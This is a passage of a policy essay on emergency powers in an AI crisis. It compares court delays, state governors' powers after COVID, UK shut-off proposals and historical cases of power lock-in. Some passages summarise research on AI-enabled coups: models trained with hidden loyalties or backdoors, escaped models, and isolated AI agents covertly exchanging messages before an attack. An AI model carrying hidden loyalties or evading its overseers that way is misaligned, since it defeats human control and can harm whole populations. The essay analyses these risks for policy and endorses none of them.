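| Akay v. Türkiye | September 2016 | April 2024 | Over 7 years | Akay won |

Only Altan was still in detention when the Court ruled. The British detainees received no more than €3,900 each. The climate protesters whom France confined in 2015 waited until 2024 for a ruling.

Part of the delay comes from a rule that people must first try the remedies available in their own country. The Turkish government dismissed about 125,000 public employees by emergency decree. When some of them went to Strasbourg, the Court told them in 2017 to apply first to a new commission that Turkey had set up. The rule is defensible, since the Court would otherwise have more cases than it could handle, but a government can gain years by creating a slow remedy at home.

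The Convention had more effect than those dates suggest, because national judges can apply it sooner than the Strasbourg court. The House of Lords relied on it in ruling against the indefinite detention of foreigners, and Parliament replaced the power three months later. The Lords ruled three years after the first detentions, while a ruling from Strasbourg took seven.

Treaty limits had the least effect on how long emergencies lasted and what came after them. No European judgment shortened the French emergency or Hungary's war emergency. After France moved its emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017, it withdrew its derogation, and the special test of strict necessity no longer applied. The permanent powers have to satisfy only the Convention's ordinary rules on proportionality. Turkey did much the same in July 2018, when it ended its emergency and within weeks passed a law keeping several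 of the powers for three more years. A government can therefore avoid the extra scrutiny that comes with declaring an emergency by writing the same powers into ordinary law.

An AI emergency would strain the timetable further. The order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. The European Court can order a state, sometimes within a day, to suspend an action while a case is pending, but it does this mainly to prevent irreparable harm such as death or torture. A company that asked it to stop officials from copying model weights could argue that the loss was irreversible, but it would probably fail.

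The quickest useful remedy in France was a domestic procedure that lets administrative judges hear urgent complaints that officials are violating a fundamental freedom. The judges are supposed to rule within 48 hours. In January 2016 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, used it to lift the confinement of Halim Abdelmalek after about ten weeks. Police had said that he was photographing the home of a journalist from *Charlie Hebdo*, the magazine where gunmen had murdered staff a year earlier. He showed that he had been visiting his mother, who lived nearby, and making a phone call. Judges could check his account in a day or two because it concerned an ordinary visit and a phone call. To check a claim that an AI model can break into power stations, they would need the model, the government's evidence and someone who could test one against the other.

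## State governors' powers after COVID and proposals for an AI emergency

In the United States, state governors hold much of the emergency power, which they use mostly for storms, floods and fires. All fifty used it against COVID-19. According to Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026), sixteen states, home to about 43% of Americans, then reduced their governors' powers. Legislatures wrote many state emergency laws long before AI was a concern, so a governor facing an AI incident would have to adapt them. In the UK, members of both houses of Parliament have instead proposed a new power to shut down data centres and AI systems.

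### What a governor can already do

State laws often define a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, according to an October 2026 Cato Institute article. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulatory statutes, restrict people's movement and commandeer private property. Governors can also redirect public money and call out the National Guard.

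Suppose the hackers in the invented water case had cut off water to eleven towns in one state. The president can use IEEPA only if there is a foreign threat, but a governor could act on the loss of water alone, whoever caused it. The governor could waive purchasing rules to buy pumps that day. Under a broad statute, the governor might also take over computers at a local data centre to run AI models that look for the intruders.

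These powers apply only within the state, so the governor could do little to a company elsewhere that had sold the hackers access to its model. If the company were in the governor's state, an order to shut the model down would also cut off customers in the other 49, and the company would argue that the Constitution leaves interstate trade to Congress. California's governor would matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. California isn't among the sixteen states on Schwab's list.

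A few laws already treat emergencies differently according to their cause. In Alaska, an emergency declared because of an enemy or terrorist attack, or a credible threat of one, can last only 30 days unless the legislature extends it by law, according to NCSL's *Legislative Oversight of Emergency Executive Powers*.

### The limits that followed COVID

Courts upheld most state COVID measures in the roughly 1,000 lawsuits filed against them. Only one case, in Michigan, permanently removed an emergency power.

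Michigan had two emergency laws. Under the 1976 law, the governor needs the legislature's agreement to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, treats that law as a model. The 1945 law had no time limit, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on it when the legislature refused to extend the COVID emergency. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down the 1945 law 4–3, along party lines. The majority held that the legislature had given the governor its lawmaking power indefinitely, without enough standards to guide how she used it. A time limit in one statute does little to restrain a governor who can use another statute without one.

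In Pennsylvania the legislature tried to end Governor Tom Wolf's COVID emergency by a resolution that it refused to send him for signature or veto. The state's Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in 2020, much as the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Chadha*. The legislature then sought to amend the state constitution, which it could do without the governor by passing the same text in two successive sessions and putting it to the voters. They approved it in May 2021 by about 52% to 48%. An emergency now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's signature. It soon used this power to end the COVID emergency.

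Other states changed their statutes, in some cases over the governor's veto. These examples come from Schwab and from Ballotpedia's *Changes to state emergency power laws in response to the coronavirus*:

| State | How long an emergency lasts without the legislature | Related rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 15 days | A council of legislators can cancel individual orders |
| Montana | 21 days | Both chambers must approve an extension |
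| Kentucky | 30 days | The attorney general must approve any suspension of a statute |
| Arkansas | 60 days, for public health emergencies | An extension goes ahead unless a legislative council vetoes it |
| Ohio | 90 days | The legislature must approve an extension |

Some legislatures also ruled out particular actions. Idaho stopped its governor from altering any statute in an emergency. Fourteen states barred governors from changing gun rules, though no governor had tried to. In Texas, according to Schwab, only the legislature can now restrict business operations in an emergency. Texas adopted that rule in response to the closure of shops and restaurants, but it might also prevent a governor from using an emergency to close a data centre.

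Pushback against governors' COVID powers was strongest where Republican legislatures faced Democratic governors, and the Cato Institute gives this as one of its reasons for acting early on AI. The COVID reforms came after governors had used the powers, so legislators were voting on a particular governor's decisions as well as on the rules.

### What the limits have done

Schwab argues that the new limits will make disaster response worse, but he concedes that researchers have yet to test this. His examples are hypothetical. In one, a Montana wildfire is only 40% contained when the 21 days run out, and the members of a part-time legislature can't gather in time to vote. Schwab is a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, so he has seen the problem from the governor's side.

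One risk is that a state could lose disaster aid if its emergency declaration lapsed too soon, because federal guidance makes an active state declaration a practical necessity for that aid. State emergency managers raised similar concerns in NEMA's *Addressing State Emergency and Disaster Authorities 2021* (2021), when legislators in more than 30 states and territories were proposing limits on emergency powers.

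Supporters of the limits don't have better evidence. Nick Murray, an analyst at the Maine Policy Institute, ranked the states by how tightly their laws bind governors and put Kansas first, but the ranking doesn't measure how well states handled disasters. Kentucky would be a good place to look for evidence, because its 30-day limit took effect in 2021 and the state has since had deadly tornadoes and floods.

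Many legislatures also lack a way to correct a single order. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, describes their power as an on/off switch, since they can only end the whole emergency or leave all of it in place. After the water attack, legislators might want to keep the order that let towns buy pumps and cancel the one that took over a data centre. Weiss proposes a fast-track vote on the governor's policies, inspired by the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress quickly cancel a federal agency's new rule.

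### Writing the limits before an AI emergency

The Cato Institute expects governors to be tempted to use every power they have, because an AI emergency would be new and complicated. It wants legislatures to change four parts of the law first:

- The trigger should depend on objective, verifiable findings, perhaps by a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety, or a laboratory's own unchecked warning, shouldn't be enough.
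- A declaration should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- It should then last for a fixed time, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
- The legislature should list which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

The last change would probably matter most. A governor with the power to commandeer property can do a lot of damage in 14 days, particularly if officials copy a model's weights.

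The Cato Institute quotes the *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001) as a precedent for an expert check. The act tells the governor to consult the public health authority before declaring an emergency. It is a weak precedent, because the next sentence lets the governor skip the consultation "when the situation calls for prompt and timely action", which describes most emergencies. The governor can renew the declaration every 30 days, and the legislature can't end it for the first 60. The act also covers only threats of illness, so it would apply to an outbreak that someone had caused with an AI model's help, but not to a hacked power grid.

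The Cato Institute's list doesn't include the courts. ALEC's *Emergency Power Limitation Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, would require narrowly tailored orders and give people a fast route to a judge. The fast route would suit an AI company, since losing a few weeks' business might matter more to it than a ruling the following year.

### The Texas pause on grid connections

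None of these limits would have applied when Texas governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centres on 3 August 2026. He told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, the operator of its main power grid, to audit every data centre project seeking a connection. No project could move forward until they had finished, and Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) describes this as an immediate pause on approvals.

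Abbott's reason was the strain on the grid. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), ERCOT was considering requests for over 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand. Data centres accounted for about 90% of that. Developers often request more power than they will use, so checking the requests was sensible. But Abbott also demanded details of tax breaks, noise, water use and ownership, most of which have little bearing on the grid's reliability. Webb (2026) points out in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that Abbott was also running for re-election that autumn.

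The governor's announcement didn't mention a declared emergency. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, traces the regulatory basis to Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law that makes electricity users of 75 megawatts or more disclose information and accept cuts in their consumption. ERCOT suspended notices it was due to send to large projects on 7 August, and planned to ask the commission for a "good cause exception" on 20 August. This suggests the governor's letter didn't change the rules by itself. The commission, whose members Abbott appoints, still had to excuse ERCOT from following them.

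The announcement set no deadline for the audit, so the pause would last as long as the audit did. The legislature wasn't due to meet until January 2027, and only the governor can call it back sooner. Abbott used ordinary regulation, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June, so legislators had no emergency declaration to end.

The pause applied only to data centres that hadn't yet connected, so the same order would be useless against a model that was already attacking something. But a governor who thought AI companies were growing too fast could use it to slow their expansion in the state without having to prove that a model was dangerous.

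### British proposals for a shut-off power

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under the country's cyber rules. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, working with the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a clause adding a power to shut them down in an AI emergency. Eleven other MPs from several parties signed it (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). The government didn't endorse the clause, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

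Ministers later proposed a different power in the House of Lords. Under these "vendor-related directions", a minister could order an organisation to stop using a supplier's product, as UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) shows. The two proposals compare as follows with the American limits on governors:

| | Sobel's shut-off clause | UK vendor directions | Cato Institute's limits |
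|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped compromise important networks and that this poses a catastrophic risk | A possible risk to national security from a supplier's goods or services | Objective findings, perhaps from an independent body |
| Who decides | The Secretary of State | The Secretary of State | The governor |
| Time limit | None | The direction needn't state an end date | About 14 days without the legislature |
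| Review | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate | Prior consultation and written reasons, unless national security requires otherwise | A vote to ratify, and another for each renewal |

Sobel's clause would miss some of the cases that worry people most. It covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to essential services, so a model that a company was still testing might not qualify, even if it had escaped. The clause also requires a compromise to have happened already, so a minister couldn't act on a credible warning alone.

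The clause is weaker on how a shutdown ends. An operator could restart a data centre only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another, and the minister would not have to justify keeping it closed by any set date. Parliament would debate the minister's report but wouldn't have to vote. The clause expressly lets the High Court cancel measures or award compensation only when the minister has enforced the rules against an operator, for example by closing its premises. An operator that obeyed the original order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

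Shutting down a whole data centre could cause a disaster. Sobel, quoting the government, told the Commons on 16 June that data centres support almost all economic activity, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). His clause also allows a minister to shut down only the AI system, which would be far better, provided the operator can tell which of its machines are running it.

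In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This is a fair objection, because closing a British data centre would not stop a model running in Virginia. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the American order that had just cut foreigners off from Fable 5. The US government can already cut off the models that many British people use.

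Vendor directions would partly solve this problem, because they apply to the customer. A minister could order a British power company to disable an AI model wherever the model was running. Both houses would first have to approve regulations covering that type of company, though urgent cases would have a quicker procedure. But the threshold is much lower than Sobel's, because the minister need only consider that a risk "could arise" and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The minister could also forbid the company to reveal that the order exists, which would make it hard for anyone else to object. So the government resisted a power limited to catastrophes while asking for one it could use far more often.

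### Whether tight limits would slow the response

Schwab thinks emergencies need quick decisions from one person, and that legislatures are badly suited to making them. An AI incident might develop in hours. The Cato Institute replies that none of its reforms would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. This is true of time limits, since even a 14-day limit would allow an immediate shutdown.

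The requirement for independent findings is a harder problem because, if a model escaped from a laboratory, only the company might have evidence, and a governor who had to wait for outside experts could lose a day or more. A better rule would let the governor act on reasonable belief for, say, 72 hours and require an independent finding to continue. That would keep most of the protection, because officials would know that someone would soon check their claims.

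Part-time legislatures create a different risk, that an order could lapse because members were at home. Schwab suggests a declaration should automatically call the legislature into session. This would make the Cato Institute's 14-day limit safer, although he opposes limits of that kind. Idaho's voters instead decided in 2022 to let legislative leaders call a special session if 60% of the members of each chamber ask for one.

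Rules against repeat emergency declarations need more careful drafting for AI. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model state laws, published a public health act in 2023 that would bar a governor from declaring a substantially similar emergency for at least 15 days after the last one expires. No state legislature has taken it up. The rule would stop a governor from renewing an emergency under a new name, but it could also block a new declaration if copies of an escaped AI system reappeared on other computers a week after everyone thought it was gone. An exception for new evidence of harm would deal with this.

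Officials could act faster with a narrow power they had prepared to use than with a broad one they had to improvise. Under Sobel's clause, data centre operators would have to install shut-off equipment, set up secure communication channels with the minister and hold regular drills. Without that preparation, officials would spend the first hours looking for the relevant statute, contact details and someone who knew which servers to turn off. Preparation would matter less if one cooperative company ran the model on its own service, as Anthropic did when it switched off its models within hours. It would matter much more if dozens of companies ran copies, or if the operator refused to shut the model down.

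Detecting problems sooner could save more time than any of this. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A faster order wouldn't have helped until someone detected the activity.

The British government has done more about detecting AI incidents than about shutting systems down. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers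 could be hard to enforce abroad, but companies that want British customers have some reason to cooperate. In the United States, Wiblin sees signs that two thirds of Congress, enough to override a veto, might support compulsory incident reports and kill switches.

Wiblin also wants people to draft AI laws now. He expects legislators to be far more willing to act after a shocking incident, but the typical legislator in the debate will know much less about AI than now. Wiblin wants stronger rules on AI companies and the Cato Institute wants limits on officials, but both have good reason to finish their drafts before the next attack. Legislators who leave out an end date may not soon get another chance to add one. Michigan's 1945 law had no end date, and it stood for 75 years before a court struck it down.

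## Whether an AI crisis would make concentrated control permanent

An emergency power that legislators create without an end date can last for generations. With AI, the greater fear is lock-in, meaning that control taken in a crisis outlasts it and is very hard to reverse. The table below compares the cases so far, ordered roughly by how much the government gave back, from everything to little.

| Case | What set it off | What the government took | Who could stop it | How it ended |
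|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | A threat the president largely invented | Briefly, political and press freedom | National Assembly | Assembly vote; over in six hours |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Looming strike in wartime | Mills and wage-setting | Courts, Congress | Supreme Court ruling after eight weeks |
| US telephones, 1918–19 | War | Lines and rates | Congress | Congress ordered their return after a year |
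| US railways, 1917–20 | War | Running of the railways | Congress | Congress set a date; 26 months in all |
| India, 1975–77 | Protests and a court ruling against the prime minister | Liberty, the press, an election | Parliament, which she controlled | She called an election and lost; 21 months |
| Border wall, 2019–21 | Congress's refusal of money | Military construction funds | Congress, subject to a veto | Next president ended it after 23 months |
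| AI reporting duty, 2023–25 | Worry about powerful models | Information from developers | Courts, any later president | Next president revoked it after 15 months |
| Tariffs, 2025–26 | Drugs and trade deficits | Power to tax imports | Courts, or Congress with a veto-proof vote | Supreme Court ruling; other tariff laws partly filled the gap |
| US governors, from 2020 | COVID-19 | Business, movement, spending | Legislatures, courts | Emergencies over; sixteen states cut the powers |
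| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A reported jailbreak | Access to two models | Commerce Department, courts in theory | Order withdrawn after 18 days; Anthropic's promises remain |
| US census, 1942–47 | War | Confidential answers | Congress | Power lapsed; Treasury already had the names |
| France, 2015–17 | Terrorist attacks | Searches and confinement without a judge | Parliament | Milder versions now permanent |
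| Hungary, 2020–26 | Pandemic, then a neighbour's war | Lawmaking by decree | Parliament, which the government controlled | Government lost an election; decrees now ordinary law |
| Texas data centres, 2026 | Strain on the grid | New grid connections | Governor, utility commission | No deadline in the order |
| Anthropic's supply chain label, 2026 | Contract dispute | Right to supply the Pentagon | Courts | One law's label survives; rehearing request |
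| Export controls, 2001–18 | Lapsed statute | Licensing of exports | Congress | Permanent statute |
| Atomic energy, from 1946 | Wartime bomb project | Plants, fuel, inventions, information | Congress | Industry opened from 1954; secrecy remains |
| Germany, 1930–45 | Budget deadlock, then the Reichstag fire | Rights and lawmaking | Reichstag, which the president could dissolve | Defeat in war |

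In each of the first seven rows, the government gave up nearly all the control it had taken, and did so within 26 months. Short duration may cause reversal, or it may just be a sign that someone powerful opposed the measure from the start. In most of these cases, people who were visibly losing something stayed free to act. The steel companies sued at once, telephone customers saw their bills go up, and Korean legislators climbed fences to vote. India fits less well, because the government had jailed many of its opponents, and voters could remove Gandhi only because she called an election.

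Where emergency control lasted, legislators had usually moved it into ordinary law, as they did with export controls, French house searches and Hungarian decrees. The people it harmed were often few, unpopular or unaware of the harm. Germany's dictatorship was different because it used terror to stay in power.

These proportions say little about the odds for the next emergency. They come from famous cases, and emergencies that end quietly seldom become famous.

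### The ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known explanation of why government stays larger after a crisis. He argued that American government grew in jumps during wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but never back to the size it would have reached without the crisis. He called this a ratchet and gave two causes. Officials in a crisis prefer commands, such as conscription and price controls, to taxes because commands hide the cost, and people who have lived under the controls get used to them. Hugh Johnson, who had worked with the board that directed American industry in 1918, ran Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration in 1933.

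Federal spending around the Second World War only weakly supports Higgs's ratchet theory. It rose from about a tenth of national output in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948. Legal powers fit the theory much better. Congress returned the railways in 1920 but kept the power to take them again, and when Roosevelt closed the country's banks in 1933, he relied on a wartime law from 1917. But the sixteen states that cut their governors' powers after COVID ended up with less emergency power than before, which the theory doesn't predict.

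The June 2026 order against Anthropic followed the pattern on a small scale. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares it to a country with no drug regulator banning a new medicine outright after a few patients have side effects, moving within weeks from almost no control to extremely strict control. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author supports AI oversight, objects that the government used the "least answerable instrument it had" ten days after choosing voluntary review. The order later ended, but Anthropic's promises about future models remained.

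### Whether law or politics does the work

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute the ratchet theory, which holds that emergency powers outlast the emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they asked why a public that accepted controls while frightened would be unable to undo them once calm. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that courts and legislatures do little to restrain a modern executive because they know less, move more slowly and tend to defer in a crisis. In their view, presidents are still constrained by elections and the need for public support.

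The return of the telephones fits this view, as do the elections in India and Hungary. The border wall fits it even better, since Congress voted twice to end the emergency without success, and then the voters replaced the president. The steel and tariff cases don't fit. In both, a president stopped because the Supreme Court told him to. Truman was deeply unpopular by 1952, so Posner and Vermeule could say that defying the Court would have done him too much political damage, but they could say the same about almost any ruling that a president obeys.

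In South Korea, law and politics were hard to separate. The constitution made the Assembly's vote to lift martial law binding, but crowds and hesitant soldiers allowed members to hold it.

The political check works only against harm that voters can see, and a secret copy of a model would do them no visible harm. Posner and Vermeule's theory therefore implies that secret control of AI is more worrying than a public seizure.

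### Rising majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergencies harder to extend the longer they lasted. Under his plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), a president could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

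In a full US House of Representatives, the thresholds would be 218, 261, 305 and 348 votes. From about the seventh month, any 88 members could end the emergency. Ackerman would also give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee it, so that those with a reason to object could see the evidence. South Africa's constitution has a milder version that requires 60% of the lower house for every extension after the first.

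His proposal would stop a government that can't persuade people outside its own party, but it would do much less when fear is widespread. French deputies approved the first extension of the Paris emergency by 551 votes to 6, and the one after the Nice attack by 489 to 26. A high threshold also doesn't help if the government can intimidate the minority. Hitler's Enabling Act would have met even the 80% threshold.

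Like Senator Lee's expiry rule, the proposal would do little for an AI company unless the order against it depended on a declared emergency.

### Evidence from many countries

Case studies can't show how often emergencies do lasting damage. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have tried to measure it by coding national constitutions by how easily a leader can declare an emergency and how much power doing so brings. About nine constitutions in ten have emergency clauses. By their count, at least 137 countries were under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014.

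A 2020 study of 79 countries compared terrorist attacks, emergency declarations and repression. More attacks made a declaration more likely, but leaders were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it. This gives some support to Posner and Vermeule. Repression rose substantially after governments declared emergencies. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks, which casts doubt on whether the extra powers worked.

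*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, a 2022 paper by Bjørnskov and Voigt, looked at natural disasters. They found that the more advantages a constitution's emergency provisions gave the executive, the more people died in a disaster of the same severity. They hadn't expected this, and they think the most likely reason is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

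Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) comes closest to addressing whether concentrated control would become permanent. It followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while it was under a state of emergency. If 4% of democracies declined in an ordinary year, for example, 7% would decline in a year under emergency, and the great majority would still get through the year without declining.

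None of these studies can fully separate the effects of an emergency declaration from the effects of whatever prompted it. A leader who is already attacking the courts may declare an emergency as one more step, and terrorism damages democracies even without an emergency declaration. The studies also count only declared emergencies, so they would miss something like the export-control order of June 2026. They are still decent evidence against both the view that emergency powers are harmless and the view that countries rarely recover from them.

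### Why AI control might be harder to give up

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts lock-in also has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. There are four main explanations for why they would fail in the case of AI.

A government that gave up a model could secretly keep copies of its weights, in which case handing it over would not end the government's control. But frontier models become outdated quickly, so the copies would help make that control permanent mainly if the government could keep developing them.

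Most seizures of power need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways. A head of state or company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model during training, and it might survive in every system built from that model. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) draws on their paper and adds that whoever controlled a superintelligent system could stage a "snap coup" before existing authorities could respond, for instance by inserting a backdoor.

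An emergency gives a leader a reason to deploy machines quickly, keep access to them narrow and skip the tests that might find a hidden loyalty in them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas bombing a tank only destroys it.

Machines might sometimes guard against a coup better than soldiers do. On the night Yoon declared martial law, each officer had to decide under pressure whether to obey. If one model ran every drone, whoever trained it would make that decision in advance for all of them. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders might refuse more reliably than frightened young soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such training, along with independent audits and several competing suppliers for military systems. But a government that could force a company to retrain its model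 could also have the refusals removed. That makes forced retraining more dangerous for democracy than priority access or a temporary shutdown, although a shutdown is more conspicuous.

An early lead in AI might widen because AI can help design better AI, whereas seizing a steel mill didn't make a country better at seizing others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger over time even when everyone follows the same growth path.

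If one developer is six months ahead of another and capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6 and the one after that 3, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable after 12 months, twice as capable after 18, and about 2.8 times as capable after 21, although the follower is still six months behind.

A government could unintentionally make concentrated control of AI permanent in a crisis. If it halted every company's training after an accident but let one project continue under military guard, that project's lead would grow throughout the pause. The project could then use its lead to stop the others for good, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes as permanently cementing the first developer's position. This argument depends on growth accelerating for long enough. If progress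 slows because chips, electricity or experiments run short, the other projects catch up.

**Dependence.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people may soon need AI systems to take part in society at all, and that a few companies will control access to them. The same could happen inside a government. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude after only about two years of use. An agency that had replaced most of its caseworkers with a seized model would need to recruit and train people before it could give the model up, so its managers would have a strong reason to ask for another extension. This explanation needs the least new technology of the four, because it only requires agencies to behave as they usually do.

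*The AI Risk Spectrum* also claims that this infrastructure will make concentrated power nearly impossible to reverse once established. The evidence so far doesn't support so strong a claim. In Anthropic's tests, a Chinese competitor's model could reproduce the exploit that had alarmed officials in June, which suggests that competitors can still catch up.

### Could a government run what it took?

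The June order set off a short exchange about how much power the government had. In Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, the economist Tyler Cowen listed constraints on the US government. It needs the main AI companies to stay in business and wants their share offerings to go reasonably well. It can't cut everybody off, because it wants to use access to American models as an instrument of power abroad. It has to stay ahead of China. It needs rules it can enforce, and a "US citizens only" rule isn't enforceable. Open models keep improving whatever it does. And it couldn't nationalise the companies and then run them effectively.

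Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, replied that automated research would remove one of these constraints. His point applies most directly to nationalisation. Cowen's claim is plausible today because a laboratory's value lies partly in its researchers, many of them foreign, who could resign after a takeover. If the models did the research themselves, officials would need only the weights, the computers and a small staff, so the threat of resignations would protect the company much less.

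Curran is probably right about the direction, but the constraint would weaken gradually. According to Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research, which means people in his position don't think this has happened yet. Even a fully automated laboratory needs new chips, and the most advanced ones are mostly made in Taiwan, in factories that depend on Dutch machines. An American president can't requisition the factories or the machines. Someone must also decide which research to pursue, and officials who replaced a company's leadership would be making those decisions for the first time during an emergency.

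In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, Cowen discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, which gives him an interest in the matter. His short-term forecast was still good. He guessed that the government would take some precautions and then let the model return, perhaps with more safeguards, and this happened within three weeks. He also expected the episode to repeat itself and to leave both the companies and the government weaker each time. The White House's later request to OpenAI fits his prediction of a repeat, but Anthropic's valuation in November doesn't fit his prediction that the companies would be weakened.

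### Other reasons for doubt

Several companies have comparable models, so a government that took over one would still face the others, and might even help them. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* criticizes the June order for singling out the laboratory that had just pulled clearly ahead. A leader who wanted a monopoly would have to act against every developer at once, and each could sue, complain publicly or warn its foreign customers.

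Foreign rivals protect less against permanent control than they seem to. They prevent a single government from dominating the world, but a government can dominate its own citizens without a lead over China, as long as it is much stronger than its domestic opponents. A foreign rival also gives the government a lasting excuse for keeping that control, as the Soviet Union gave the United States for atomic secrecy.

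Courts and elections have reversed a good deal of emergency power, and a U.S. president can't postpone a congressional election by declaring an emergency. In November 2026 voters gave both houses to the party opposed to the president, during a dispute about his powers over AI. Anyone who thinks AI will defeat this check needs to explain where in the process that would happen. A model could help a government draft more defensible orders, target opponents or flood the news. It couldn't easily stop fifty states from counting ballots unless officials had already handed the counting, the policing or the courts over to systems they controlled.

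Reversal also takes time, and AI might leave less of it. The Supreme Court took eight weeks to stop Truman's steel seizure, which was quick, and ten months to stop the tariffs. The ordinary checks would have several chances to stop an AI-enabled takeover that took years. But if it took one weekend, the outcome would depend on how soldiers, engineers and machines behaved on the spot, and South Korea is the only example in the record of a check that worked so fast.

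Control concentrated during an AI crisis in the next few years seems more likely to be temporary than permanent, because a government would still depend on too many people and suppliers. Curran's argument and the prospect of automated forces are reasons to expect this to change. Safeguards would have to be in place before then, because adding them afterwards would be much harder.

### The opposite worry

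Many people fear that the government will do too little and leave a handful of companies in control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats corporate and state concentration as two versions of one problem, because both leave individuals with less freedom. Companies gain control through data and computing power, and states through surveillance and automated administration.

Voters can't remove a company's chief executive. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, responded to Wang's warning by noting that Wang hadn't suggested Meta should stop or that the government should make it stop. Fithian wants "democratic government, not Big Tech" to set the agenda, Common Dreams reports. Spencer Ackerman objects that a draft bill Anthropic is promoting would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A company that helps choose the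 threshold for regulating itself has a lot of influence, even if the threshold is reasonable. Davidson and his co-authors take the danger from company leaders as seriously as the danger from presidents, because whoever trains a model is best placed to give it a hidden loyalty.

Competition and criminal law still limit companies in ways that don't apply to a government. A company can't lawfully detain anybody, and its customers can usually leave. The best argument for state action is that these limits would fail if one company got far ahead in AI. But the state would then control the most advanced AI as well as the police, which is the best argument against it.

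The most worrying arrangement might be a partnership between the government and AI companies, because each side would lose its reason to check the other. According to the R Street Institute, the press reported in the spring of 2026 that senior officials were in preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about the government acquiring shares or sharing profits. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by shutting down one of the company's models, and might gain by shutting down a competitor's. Independent regulators and a ban on using shareholder votes to direct the models would reduce that conflict of interest but not remove it.

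### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest American arrangement for controlling AI did not involve an emergency. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House accord with six technology companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and they report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

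According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Trump had said he would model the new task force on the Space Force. The two are similar mostly in name. Congress created the Space Force by statute in 2019 and gave it a budget and troops, whereas the president needed only to announce the task force.

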